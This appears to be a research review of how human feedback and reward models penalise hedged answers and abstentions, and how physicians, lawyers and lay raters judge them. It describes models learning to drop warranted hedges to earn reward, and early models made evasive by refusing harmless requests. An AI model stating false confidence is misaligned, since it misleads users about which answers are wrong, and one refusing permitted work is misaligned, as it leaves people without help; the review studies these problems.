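### Models before and after training on human feedback

If preference data discourages hedging, models should hedge less after training on it. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: a base model, one fine-tuned on example responses, and one trained with RLHF. They also compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2. When prompted to state their certainty, the models without RLHF produced more expressions of doubt than of certainty, while the models with RLHF did the opposite.

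A drop in hedging alone could reverse the order, so the result fits raters who dislike doubt but are indifferent to certainty. The result is also weak evidence about the cause, because only the GPT-3 comparison separates human feedback from learning by example, and developers may have changed other things between versions. The researchers also didn't train any of these models on the four datasets, so they can't connect the change to the votes they counted.

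Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a similar change in two open models. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10 after every answer to common-sense questions. The models used a wide range of scores before training on preferences and mostly the top of the scale afterwards.

### How reward models score hedges

Zhou and colleagues used the OpenAssistant reward model to score different openings for answers to "What is the capital of X?" Plain openings averaged 4.03, openings that expressed certainty 0.82, and hedged openings −1.86.

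If these numbers are read as Bradley-Terry scores, they imply that a plain opening would beat a hedged one 99.7% of the time. In the data behind this reward model, plain openings won closer to 53% or 55% of the time. The reward model seems to have greatly exaggerated a slight preference.

But the test responses stopped at phrases such as "I think it's" and never named a city, so they looked unlike anything a rater would normally see. The openings that expressed certainty also scored 3.2 points below the plain ones, which a dislike of doubt can't explain.

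*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test, which used complete answers. It included the same OpenAssistant model and four newer ones, among them the leader on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. The questions covered mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer appeared in a direct form ("The answer is...") and a hedged form ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is...").

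They think a reward model should rank responses in the same order as OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, from a direct correct answer down to a direct wrong one, except that they didn't test responses that give no answer.

All five reward models departed from this order. When the correct answer was hedged, they scored it above a direct wrong answer 22.6 percentage points less often on average. When both answers were wrong, they usually scored the direct one higher. The only exception among the 20 combinations of reward model and question set was the AllenAI model on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with believable wrong answers, where it scored the hedged answer higher 63% of the time.

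The researchers also tried to correct the bias. The table shows results before and after the correction, with the percentages averaged over the four question sets:

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged (points) | Hedged correct beats direct wrong | Hedged wrong beats direct wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 → −3.6 | 40% → 49% | 34% → 46% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 30.6 → −1.5 | 28% → 60% | 5% → 60% |
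| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.1 → 1.8 | 53% → 74% | 13% → 64% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 22.6 → 0.5 | 52% → 75% | 26% → 70% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 27.1 → 0.8 | 46% → 72% | 5% → 60% |

Before the correction, three of the five reward models scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged correct one more often than the reverse. With the other two, each answer scored higher nearly half the time. A language model trained against any of the five could often earn more reward by dropping a hedge than by getting the answer right.

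The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty for hedges, far smaller than the test with unfinished answers suggested. But adding the penalty back shows that, even without hedges, it picked the right answer only about 50% of the time. That is no better than chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. The newer models are more accurate and penalise hedges more.

### Correcting a reward model

A reward model first converts a response into a long list of numbers and then calculates a score from that list. Fein and colleagues averaged the lists for hedged answers and for direct ones, and treated the difference as a direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each new response before the reward model scored it:

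h_new = h − (p · h)p

Here h is the list of numbers and p is the hedging direction, scaled to length 1. The product p · h measures how much of h lies in that direction, so subtracting (p · h)p removes the hedging component and leaves the rest unchanged. The method needs no retraining, and a few hundred example questions per set were usually enough to find the direction.

The correction nearly eliminated the accuracy penalty. A perfect reward model would always score a hedged wrong answer above a direct wrong one, but the corrected models did so only 46% to 70% of the time.

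Before the correction, the three Skywork models gave the direct version of a correct answer the higher score at least 79% of the time on every question set, even on questions where they would otherwise have picked a wrong answer. After it, all five models still favoured the direct version on questions they could answer. More encouragingly, on questions they got wrong, they favoured the hedged version in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. So the reward models had some information about which questions they would get wrong, but the bias against hedging had obscured it.

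The correction didn't harm general performance, with average accuracy on RewardBench 2 unchanged at 70.1%. When the original and corrected models disagreed there, GPT-5.1 rated the corrected models' choices as more uncertain, so the hedging direction applies to more than the one sentence used to find it.

A second experiment shows that such a correction can remove too much. The researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models favoured high confidence more often when the answer was correct. Full correction raised the correlation between correctness and a preference for high confidence from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. At half strength, the correlation for Skywork-Llama-8B stayed at 0.35. A developer would therefore need to tune the correction for each reward model. Fein and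 colleagues didn't train a language model with the corrected rewards, so their results don't show whether it would hedge more sensibly.

### The same response with a different confidence score

Leng and colleagues tested reward models in a similar way, but with numbers instead of hedging words. They took pairs of responses from the first RewardBench and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses differed only in this score, the reward models consistently favoured the one with the high score, whether the response had originally won or lost its comparison.

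Raters can't have taught the reward models this directly, because preference datasets contain few responses with explicit confidence scores. The reward models must have generalised from something else, perhaps hedging words or the ordinary meaning of "confidence: 2". When a reward model can't judge the answer itself, a low confidence score is a warning that the answer is probably wrong, so marking the response down is reasonable. This becomes harmful in training, where the language model can get a higher reward by leaving out the warning.

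The researchers tried two remedies. The first trains the reward model further, so that it favours high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. This ties confidence to what raters liked, which isn't always what was correct. The second leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during training:

adjusted reward = q + 2(q − a)(s − 0.5)

Here q is the response's reward without its confidence score, a is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a is 1. A response with q = 2 gets 2.8 if it states a confidence of 0.9 and 1.2 if it states 0.1. A response with q = 0 gets −0.8 if it states 0.9 and 0.8 if it states 0.1. Stating higher confidence therefore raises the reward only when the response is better than average. The formula's flaw is that the reward changes linearly with s, so the model gets the highest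 reward by claiming either full confidence or none, even when an honest estimate would be 0.7.

These are the results for Llama-3-8B when it answered the common-sense questions directly, without reasoning first:

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 71.8% | 0.208 | 0.589 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 76.4% | 0.173 | 0.582 |
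| With the retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.121 | 0.557 |
| With the adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.046 | 0.584 |

The adjusted reward reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by nearly three quarters compared with ordinary training. AUROC, which here measures how well the confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was not far above chance before the remedies and didn't improve. Users need hedges to identify which answers are wrong, and the model got no better at this, although its overall confidence became more realistic.

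Ordinary training also lowered the calibration error in this test, although Leng and colleagues say it generally made calibration worse. The model became more accurate, which can bring its accuracy closer to its high confidence. Training with a biased reward model therefore doesn't necessarily worsen a language model's calibration if it also improves the model's answers.

### Are hedged responses simply worse?

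The main objection to the dataset analysis is that raters may have rejected hedged texts because those texts were worse. Zhou and colleagues' own results support this objection. When they prompted nine models to answer questions and state their certainty, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were correct, compared with 32% of the hedged ones.

A gap of that size could explain the votes. Imagine a rater who has no opinion about hedges, chooses a right answer over a wrong one with probability q, and otherwise picks at random. If the accuracies are independent, the chance that a hedged answer beats a confident one is:

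0.5 + (q − 0.5)(0.32 − 0.53)

With q = 0.69, this comes to 46%, which matches an 8-point disadvantage for hedged texts. So raters who recognised the right answer 69% of the time could have produced the whole difference even if they didn't mind hedging. The accuracies come from quiz questions, and the texts in the preference datasets may have differed less in accuracy, but nobody seems to have checked.

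Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tried to separate tone from quality. They told language models to respond either authoritatively or "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and had separate groups rate the responses for assertiveness and for overall quality. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.68. The researchers note that this could mean either that assertive responses seem better or that better responses seem more assertive.

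The instructions also changed more than the tone. The cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and tended to make responses shorter. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin. A rater might mark this response down because it answers a different question, rather than because it admits ignorance.

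Their comparison of factual errors is more convincing because it excludes refusals. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and more of them in assertive responses. They also reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Expressing doubt can therefore lower a rating indirectly, by making a correct statement seem wrong. Adjusting for quality using raters' own judgments of accuracy would remove part of this effect and make the bias look too small.

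Sharma and colleagues avoided that problem by using GPT-4 to judge the responses. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's data, one of the sources that Zhou and colleagues analysed, and asked GPT-4 to compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, relevance and politeness. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature mattered to raters when the others were equal. The regression predicted 71.3% of raters' choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

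No single feature changed a response's chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. That corresponds to a reward gap of 0.24, twice the gap in the illustration above. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, though an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The instructions given to GPT-4 defined this tone as confident or forceful writing that "may not adequately express nuance".

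This may be consistent with the finding that raters have no preference for certainty, because a response can sound authoritative without phrases such as "I'm certain". In the trivia game described earlier, people relied on plain statements almost exactly as often as on ones that claimed certainty. Raters may like confidence without needing it stated explicitly. None of the 23 features measured hedging, so the regression is only indirect evidence that raters penalize expressions of doubt.

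The experiments with identical answers rule out differences in quality only for reward models. If hedged answers in the training data were usually worse, a reward model could learn to treat a hedge as a sign of a bad answer, even if no rater had ever objected to doubt. There is therefore good evidence that reward models are biased against hedging, but not that the bias comes from raters' preferences. To test the raters, researchers could show them both right and wrong answers, in versions that differ only in whether they include a hedge.

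### Old data and crude detection

A list of phrases is also an imprecise way to find hedges. It may flag "I think" in "I think that's a lovely idea" and miss "the evidence is mixed". Zhou and colleagues warn that others may need to adapt their method to new material, and they built it from quiz answers, which were quite unlike the summaries and conversations in their own datasets. Mistakes would make the measured difference too small if they were equally common in chosen and rejected texts, and could create or hide a difference if they were more common in one group.

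The datasets are also several years old, and their responses came from much weaker models. Raters who saw many clumsy hedges in 2021 might judge today's more specific ones differently. Fein and colleagues' tests of newer reward models suggest that the penalty has lasted, but the researchers didn't trace it to any particular training data.

Work on sycophancy shows how hedging could be analyzed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy* is the best-known source for the idea that preference data teaches flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) re-examined that idea in three datasets, including votes from Arena, using a grader that considered whether the user's claim was valid. Raters did choose the more validating response somewhat more often, but ties were common, the effect size varied between datasets, and the largest effects often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate.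 A similar analysis of hedges would first establish whether each answer was correct. If hedges lose mainly when the answer is correct, raters are only penalizing needless doubt, but if hedged wrong answers also lose to confident wrong ones, raters are rewarding false confidence.

### What the data show about abstentions

A hedged response still gives the user an answer, so we can infer little about the penalty for "I don't know" from the penalty for hedging. Several papers nevertheless treat a penalty for "I don't know" as established. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that human feedback produces models that are indifferent to truth, and states that raters penalise responses that admit uncertainty or say "I don't know", but gives no count of votes against such responses. The satisfaction ratings that Nahar and colleagues collected make the claim plausible, but they aren't preference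 data.

The Arena votes that Pasch analysed allow a rough comparison between disclaimers and refusals. Leaving out ties, the results given earlier imply a reward gap of 0.26 for technical disclaimers, which come with an attempt at the task, and 1.06 for technical refusals. On these figures, the penalty for declining is about four times the penalty for attempting the task with a disclaimer, and about nine times the penalty for a hedge in the four older datasets. But not all technical refusals are abstentions, and the count doesn't distinguish losses to correct answers, which are fair, from losses to wrong ones.

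Hosking and colleagues come closer to comparing a non-answer with a mistake. In the first part of their study, one group of people marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, and another group gave each text an overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score more than any other error, including factual errors. This may be partly because a refusal is obvious, while checking facts takes effort. Raters agreed much more about refusals than about factual errors. A refusal also leaves the whole request unanswered, whereas a factual error may affect only one sentence. The tasks were to summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides, so a lack of knowledge would have justified few of the refusals.

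Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, added an indicator for refusals to reward models trained on Anthropic's data, along with measures of length, toxicity and relevance. They report that each feature had only a weak effect on its own and that combinations mattered more. This may be consistent with the heavy penalties found elsewhere, because Anthropic's data includes many harmful requests, where a refusal may be the better response. Losses on harmless requests and wins on harmful ones could therefore cancel out. A single indicator for refusals also can't show how raters judged abstentions.

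Some developers use fixed rules instead of raters to decide the value of an abstention. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) applied such rules to answers about legal texts to create 1,220 preference pairs. An abstention beat any attempt if the text didn't contain the answer, but if it did, even a wrong attempt beat an abstention, because the rules considered whether the model had tried before they considered whether it was right. A reward model trained on these pairs would learn to value abstention when information is missing, but also to score an invented answer above "I don't know" whenever the text contains the real one.

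*HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a newer collection, could show how human raters treat abstentions. Its annotators compared two responses and explained each choice in 10 to 50 words. Researchers could search the responses for abstentions, check whether the competing answer was right, and read why the annotator chose one over the other. However, the guidelines told annotators to mark both responses as invalid if neither followed instructions or gave a correct answer. An annotator who spots a confident error might therefore reject the abstention along with it. The abstention wouldn't lose to the error, but a reward model trained only on pairs with a winner wouldn't learn that the abstention was better.

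## Do domain experts judge hedges and non-answers differently?

Nobody seems to have tested directly whether experts value hedges and abstentions more than lay raters do, though one might expect them to, since experts can often tell whether a model's doubt is justified. The best evidence is about how much experts agree with one another. Physicians agree fairly well on how a response should handle unsettled medical evidence, but less well on what it should do when the user has left something out. In the one study that asked lawyers, most preferred general information and follow-up questions to a refusal.

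### What the HealthBench physicians judged

HealthBench is OpenAI's test of how models respond to health questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments that 186 physicians made for it. For each one, a physician read a conversation, a model's response and a written criterion, then marked whether the response met the criterion. For the question about ibuprofen and lithium, a criterion might be "warns that the combination can be dangerous" or "asks what dose of lithium the person takes" (both invented).

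The physicians judged whether a response did something, or did it well enough, not which response they preferred. A physician who thought the question about the dose was pointless could still mark that criterion as met. Their disagreements therefore can't be compared directly with the split votes in preference data.

The judgments cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of a conversation, a response and one of 34 criteria. Physicians marked the criterion as met 77% of the time and disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Two people who answered "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23, or about 35.4%, of cases. Agreement corrected for chance is roughly 1 − 22.5/35.4 = 0.36, which is modest for trained professionals applying the same written criterion.

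Among the benchmark's seven themes, the rate of disagreement was lowest for hedging (19.2%) and highest for seeking context (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%).

### Missing information and unsettled science

In a separate exercise, physicians had classified 711 of the prompts by the kind of uncertainty they involved. Borgohain and Mariathas compared disagreement across the 8,526 cases based on those prompts:

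| Uncertainty in the prompt | Cases | Physicians disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only in medicine itself | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing information or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing information multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55. Unsettled science had no detectable effect on disagreement, and the 95% interval rules out a rise from 13.2% to more than about 16%.

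Physicians disagree more when a response could have asked for more information, but not when the science is unsettled. This may be because doctors share a convention of saying the evidence is mixed when the science is unsettled, but have no such convention for incomplete questions. If someone asks whether ibuprofen is safe for back pain and doesn't mention any other medicines, one physician may want the model to ask about them first, while another may be satisfied with a general answer that warns people on lithium to check with a pharmacist. Whether to ask also varied in OpenAI's own examples, where the model was supposed to ask about the blurry pill bottle but assume which Rochester the user meant.

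A second set of labels gives similar results. Among 3,230 cases where physicians had recorded whether the prompt gave enough context, disagreement was 35.3% when it didn't and 25.8% when it did.

Disagreement about hedging is low overall, but it seems to vary greatly with whether the prompt is complete. The case-weighted average of the table's three rows is 19.2%, exactly the rate for the hedging theme, so the table probably covers the cases in that theme. If so, physicians disagree about hedging only 13% of the time when the prompt is complete, but when something is missing, they disagree about it almost as often as they do about seeking context.

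The gap could also simply reflect how often responses met the criteria, because physicians disagree less when nearly every response does. Two people marking at random would disagree 13% of the time if they each marked "met" in 93% of cases, and 28% of the time if they did so in 83%. A 10-point difference in that rate could therefore produce the whole gap, and the analysis doesn't report the rate for the three groups.

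The comparison also doesn't adjust for which criteria the physicians applied. The choice of criterion explains about 4% of the variation in disagreement, and the kind of uncertainty explains about 3%. If prompts with missing information came with criteria that were harder to apply, the criteria could account for much of the effect. Because both percentages are small, clearer criteria or more complete prompts might leave most of the disagreement in place.

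The uncertainty labels describe the prompt, so the analysis doesn't separate confident answers, hedges and clarifying questions when a prompt lacks information. It also has no category for abstentions or refusals, so it can't show whether physicians disagree more about responses that decline to answer.

### Does it matter which physician judges?

Some physicians were more lenient than others, but the differences were small. Which physician gave the label explained 2.4% of the variance in the labels, while which criterion they were judging explained 15.8%. After adjusting for the criteria, the share that each physician marked as met had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across physicians. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 points, so a few very strict or lenient doctors can't be the cause of the disagreement.

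A physician could be average in general leniency but still have particular views about hedging, such as insisting on warnings but not caring about clarifying questions. When Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each physician to apply each criterion differently, these individual differences accounted for about half of the variance previously attributed to the criterion. That implies about 8% of the total variance, over three times as much as general leniency.

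The remaining 81.8% of the variance is specific to the case. It mixes real differences of opinion with carelessness and chance. Having physicians judge the same case twice would have helped separate these, but none did. The chance component could be large. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who examined the same breast biopsies twice repeated a diagnosis of atypia, a borderline abnormality, only 53% of the time.

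Judging a case in one's own specialty had no detectable effect on disagreement (p = 0.40), but the test could easily have missed a real effect because the researchers didn't know the physicians' specialties. They had a language model assign a specialty to each prompt, then assumed that each physician specialised in the field they had judged most often. On average, that field accounted for only about 42% of a physician's cases. Family medicine and internal medicine together made up 41% of the prompts, so a cardiologist who judged a typical mix of cases would probably have been classified as a family doctor.

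The most serious limitation is that 94.1% of cases had exactly two graders. When two physicians disagree, their grades don't show whether the profession is evenly divided or one of them holds an unusual view. For example, 32% of pairs would split if 20% of physicians held the minority view on every case, but also if physicians were evenly divided on 64% of cases and unanimous on the rest. Following the majority would be justified in the first situation, but in the second, 64% of cases would have no majority to follow.

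### How physicians treat incomplete answers

Physicians agree more when the task leaves less to their judgment. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten physicians marked five models' answers to fill-in-the-blank exam questions. All ten marked the same 200 questions, and kappa between pairs of physicians averaged 0.61, well above the roughly 0.36 for HealthBench. The physicians could see a reference answer, and the models were told to reply with only the missing word or term.

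The guidelines also told the physicians to mark vague, speculative or partial answers as incorrect. For example, when the question was which vitamin is important for blood clotting, "fat-soluble vitamins" was wrong because it was too general, even though vitamin K is one of them. A cautious answer that was true but incomplete therefore got the same mark as a false one. The physicians' agreement shows that they could follow these rules, but not that they would have chosen them. It also can't show how they would judge hedges, because one-word answers leave little room for any.

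Physicians in the same benchmark also agreed poorly on how difficult each question was, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. An "I don't know" is easier to excuse on a hard question, so people who disagree about difficulty will probably also disagree about which abstentions are reasonable.

Second, the physicians could decline to judge an answer if they lacked the expertise, and they differed greatly in how often they did. The median rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest questions to 13.7% on the hardest, where the middle half of the physicians ranged from about 7% to 41%. If experts differ this much in how readily they admit ignorance, they may also differ in how readily they expect a model to. But some of the physicians may have known more than others, and they weren't asked to judge a model's abstentions.

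*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark, had two groups of physicians mark the same responses from 11 models against the same criteria, making 82,500 decisions in all. One group had 90 physicians, mostly residents, who are still completing specialist training, and the other had 45, mostly more senior attending physicians. The groups marked similar shares of the criteria as met, 51% and 54%.

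Agreement between the groups averaged 0.77 on macro-F1, which is the average of the agreement on "met" and on "not met". Because each verdict made up about half of the total, this means the groups agreed on roughly 77% of decisions. Low-agreement cases often involved responses that were broadly plausible but left important details implicit, such as when to seek emergency care, who shouldn't take a medicine, or how to follow up. One physician may accept "see a doctor if it gets worse" as an emergency warning, while another wants the response to name the symptoms. As in HealthBench, physicians seem to disagree especially about responses that leave something out.

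This comparison holds the responses and criteria constant, so it is better suited than the others to testing the effect of experience. But we can't tell whether experience explains any of the remaining disagreement without knowing how often physicians within each group agreed with one another. Both groups were physicians, so the comparison does not include lay people.

### What lawyers want instead of a refusal

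Cheong, Xia and colleagues (2024), in *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But…*, asked 20 legal experts how a general-purpose chatbot should respond to people with legal problems. The group included practising lawyers, law faculty and law students, nearly all of them in the United States. In workshops held in August 2023, each expert picked a few cases from a shared list and chose among seven kinds of response:

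| Score | Kind of response |
|---|---|
| 0 | A warning that the request violates the content policy |
| 1 | A refusal that recommends seeing a professional |
| 2 | A refusal with sympathy |
| 3 | Relevant laws and facts, without an opinion |
| 4 | Help working through the question, including follow-up questions |
| 5 | Help working through possible outcomes |
| 6 | Recommended actions |

Nobody chose the content warning, few chose recommended actions, and most choices fell between the two. Cheong and colleagues also scored each expert by averaging the most generous response the expert accepted in each case. The mean of the 20 published scores is 4.0, which corresponds to helping the user work through the question.

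The experts still disagreed widely. Two averaged 1, so they accepted nothing beyond a plain refusal, while two others averaged 6 and accepted recommended actions every time. Almost all of them considered only two cases, which they chose themselves, so some of this variation may come from differences between the cases. The researchers also report that experts who used AI more in general were more open to detailed responses. That finding is weak, because a regression on 20 people with two measures of AI use wasn't statistically significant overall (p = 0.08).

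The middle options are mostly forms of partial compliance. In one example, a chatbot could say that drunk driving is illegal in Washington State without saying whether someone who fell asleep in a parked car after drinking could be guilty of it. Ordinary users in the experiment by Zheng, Hu and colleagues also preferred partial compliance to outright refusals, although they liked full answers best.

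The lawyers had reasons for holding back that a typical user might not think of. In many US states, people without a licence may give legal information but may not advise someone on their case. A court can order an AI company to hand over a user's conversations, which aren't protected the way conversations with a lawyer are. If the advice is wrong, the user may have nobody to hold responsible. Users often leave out facts that would change the answer, so several experts wanted the model to interview the user, much as a lawyer does in a first meeting.

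In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026), four lawyers each reviewed ten conversations with newer chatbots in their own field, and all complained that the chatbots didn't ask for missing facts. A personal injury lawyer noted that the chatbots didn't ask people who had been in a car accident about neurological injuries, which clients often overlook because they focus on broken bones. A foreclosure lawyer objected when chatbots explained how to stop the sale of a home without first finding out whether the owner could afford to keep it or would do better to sell it themselves.

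Asking users for more information isn't always right either. An immigration lawyer criticised a chatbot for asking about visa overstays and arrests, because the user's answers would have no legal protection. Some experts in the 2023 workshops had raised the same worry. A model that asks for all the facts a lawyer would need may therefore satisfy one expert and alarm another. This could be one reason experts disagree about seeking context, although the HealthBench physicians were judging different questions for different purposes.

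The four lawyers' reviews are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what lawyers in general prefer. Before giving their opinions, they read a court case about unlicensed legal help and saw how the researchers had labelled each response. The study doesn't report how often the lawyers agreed. The lawyers also held the chatbots to the standard of competent legal practice, although many users can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise have no help.

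Lawyers also have a financial interest in refusals because they might lose clients to chatbots, so as raters they are no more neutral than users who want an answer. Escher and colleagues cite research finding that lawyers complain about unlicensed practice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries to consumers in a given year. The lawyers' warnings may still be correct. The immigration lawyer pointed out that an application with missing forms can be rejected, and a user would probably not notice that a fluent answer had left one out.

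Developers have moved away from what most of the workshop experts wanted. Escher and colleagues tested 23 models on situations from 65 court cases, and 58.4% of responses contained the kind of legal advice that courts reserve for lawyers. Claude Fable 5 gave such advice 35.6 percentage points more often than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic revised the document that guides its models, removing an instruction to avoid giving specific legal advice. The models differ in other ways too, so the policy change may not explain the whole increase.

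*Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) reports that lay people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than on advice from lawyers. In a separate experiment, lay people could tell the two sources apart. But the participants rated pieces of advice, so the results don't show what they would have thought of a model that declined to answer.

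### Experts and lay raters on the same responses

*Large Language Models Encode Clinical Knowledge* (2022), an early medical study, had both clinicians and lay people assess the same answers to 140 consumer health questions. The answers came from clinicians, a general model called Flan-PaLM, and Med-PaLM, a version of Flan-PaLM adapted to medicine. Nine clinicians from the US, the UK and India checked the answers for errors and omissions without knowing the source. Five people in India with no medical background judged whether the answers were helpful.

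| Source of the answer | Clinicians found wrong or inappropriate content | Clinicians found important information missing | Lay raters found it helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 1.4% | 11.1% | 91.1% |
| Med-PaLM | 18.7% | 15.1% | 80.3% |
| Flan-PaLM | 16.1% | 47.2% | 60.6% |

Lay raters found Med-PaLM's answers helpful 20 percentage points more often than Flan-PaLM's, although clinicians found slightly more errors in Med-PaLM's. The lay ratings seem to depend more on completeness than accuracy. If that is generally true, lay raters will rate abstentions harshly because they are incomplete, and will be lenient toward detailed answers that are wrong.

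Three sources of answers are too few to establish such a pattern, and the two groups answered different questions. Nobody asked the clinicians whether the answers were helpful. They might well have agreed that a long answer with one mistake was more helpful than a short one that left out half of the important information. Only one clinician checked each answer, and the study didn't report separate results for hedges or non-answers.

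MultiPref is better suited to comparing experts with other raters. Two crowdworkers and two experts annotated each pair of responses. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field. Zhang and colleagues found a disagreement rate of about 39% across both groups, but researchers could separate the groups and check whether experts choose refusals or abstentions more often than crowdworkers do.

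There should be enough data. Going by the shares given earlier, annotators disagreed over refusals in some 800 to 1,000 pairs, and even more pairs must include at least one refusal. The annotators also recorded which response was more truthful and which was more helpful, so researchers could check whether experts who chose a refusal did so because they had spotted a false statement in the other response. One weakness is that a graduate degree in the right field doesn't guarantee that someone knows the answer to a particular question.

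None of these studies separates the effect of expertise from the effects of the task and the instructions. The HealthBench physicians checked criteria, the German physicians marked exam answers under strict rules, and the lawyers chose a policy for the model to follow. The same people might reach different verdicts in any of these tasks than they would in a preference vote.

A clean test would give experts and lay people the same instructions and responses, including a correct answer, a wrong answer, a hedge and an abstention. A second lay group would also be told which answer is correct. If that group judged abstentions as the experts did, the difference between the experts and the first lay group would come from knowing the answer. If it still judged them differently even with the correct answer, the experts' training or professional norms would be a more likely cause.

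## How do instructions and rubrics change the verdict?

The same refusal can earn the top mark or lose to another response, depending on the instructions raters receive. Suppose a model answers a request for malware with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) gives an example of a rule for OpenAI's raters under which a short apology and a statement of inability earn 7 out of 7. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) reports that Anthropic's raters were told to choose the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, so the same refusal would lose to one that explained what was wrong with the request. In the studies by Wester, Zheng and their colleagues, users who judged refusals without any such rules liked bare refusals least.

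### What the laboratories told their raters

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with a model and pick the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. The researchers at first mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" meant, because they expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are hard to write down.

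The instructions did give some guidance on non-answers. In one example, a user asks what a flight from Dallas to Atlanta costs, and the model has no internet access. The instructions described an invented price of $317 as "a terrible response". They rated "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" as good, and a response that admitted the same limit but guessed at a few hundred dollars as better still. This ranks a capability refusal below a hedged answer and above a made-up one. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec later ranked "no answer" in much the same way.

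The researchers also instructed workers to choose a button near the middle of the scale when both responses were equally unhelpful. They then left every comparison with the weakest preference out of the training data, which would often have excluded choices between a useless refusal and a useless answer.

Crowdworkers didn't always follow the guidance they were given. Bai and colleagues told them that lying isn't helpful and warned them about invented websites, but the workers still often preferred responses with broken links. When the researchers labelled about 320 comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

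A reward model trained on these choices picked the better response in 86% of a separate set of comparisons written by Anthropic researchers. In the three cases where it was most confidently wrong, it scored a sophisticated but misleading response above one that admitted ignorance. In the most extreme case, a user asked how the US presidential election works. One response apologised for not knowing and suggested Google, while the other gave a detailed account with the wrong number of electors. The reward model gave the detailed account a much higher score.

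Three cases are weak evidence, and these human-written falsehoods were unlike the reward model's training data, which contained only responses written by models. The verdict that "I don't know" was better is also open to dispute, because someone who read the flawed account would at least have learned that electors choose the president.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank responses for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers describe the latter two as what they really cared about. Contractors following the training instructions probably preferred a plausible guess to an abstention, since an abstention's main merit is that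 it isn't false.

The evaluation instructions let a response win on helpfulness only if it was much more helpful than the alternative, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A false assurance that ibuprofen is safe with lithium fails at least two of these conditions. A detailed answer about a film could meet all three and beat "I don't know", even if it got one date slightly wrong.

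Under these instructions, contractors could also mark down a hedged response. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, contractors had to treat "It's not totally clear" as misleading, because she never went to jail, and prefer a response that rejected the premise.

### Raters stop rewarding evasion

Anthropic changed its instructions to raters after the earlier ones made its model evasive. In its early work on harmful conversations, raters compared responses only by how harmful they were. Responses like "I can't answer that" are harmless, so raters tended to prefer them, and the trained model often refused to discuss controversial questions. After an objectionable request, it could keep giving evasive responses for the rest of the conversation.

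*Constitutional AI* instructed raters to prefer a thoughtful response over an evasive one when both were equally harmless. Under earlier instructions without this rule, a model trained to be both helpful and harmless had scored far better on harmlessness than one trained only to be helpful, but the gap was much smaller under the new instructions. The researchers suspect that the rule lowered the first model's scores because it was evasive, and raised the helpful-only model's scores. But they had also switched to a different company's workers and retrained the models, so the instructions may not explain the whole change.

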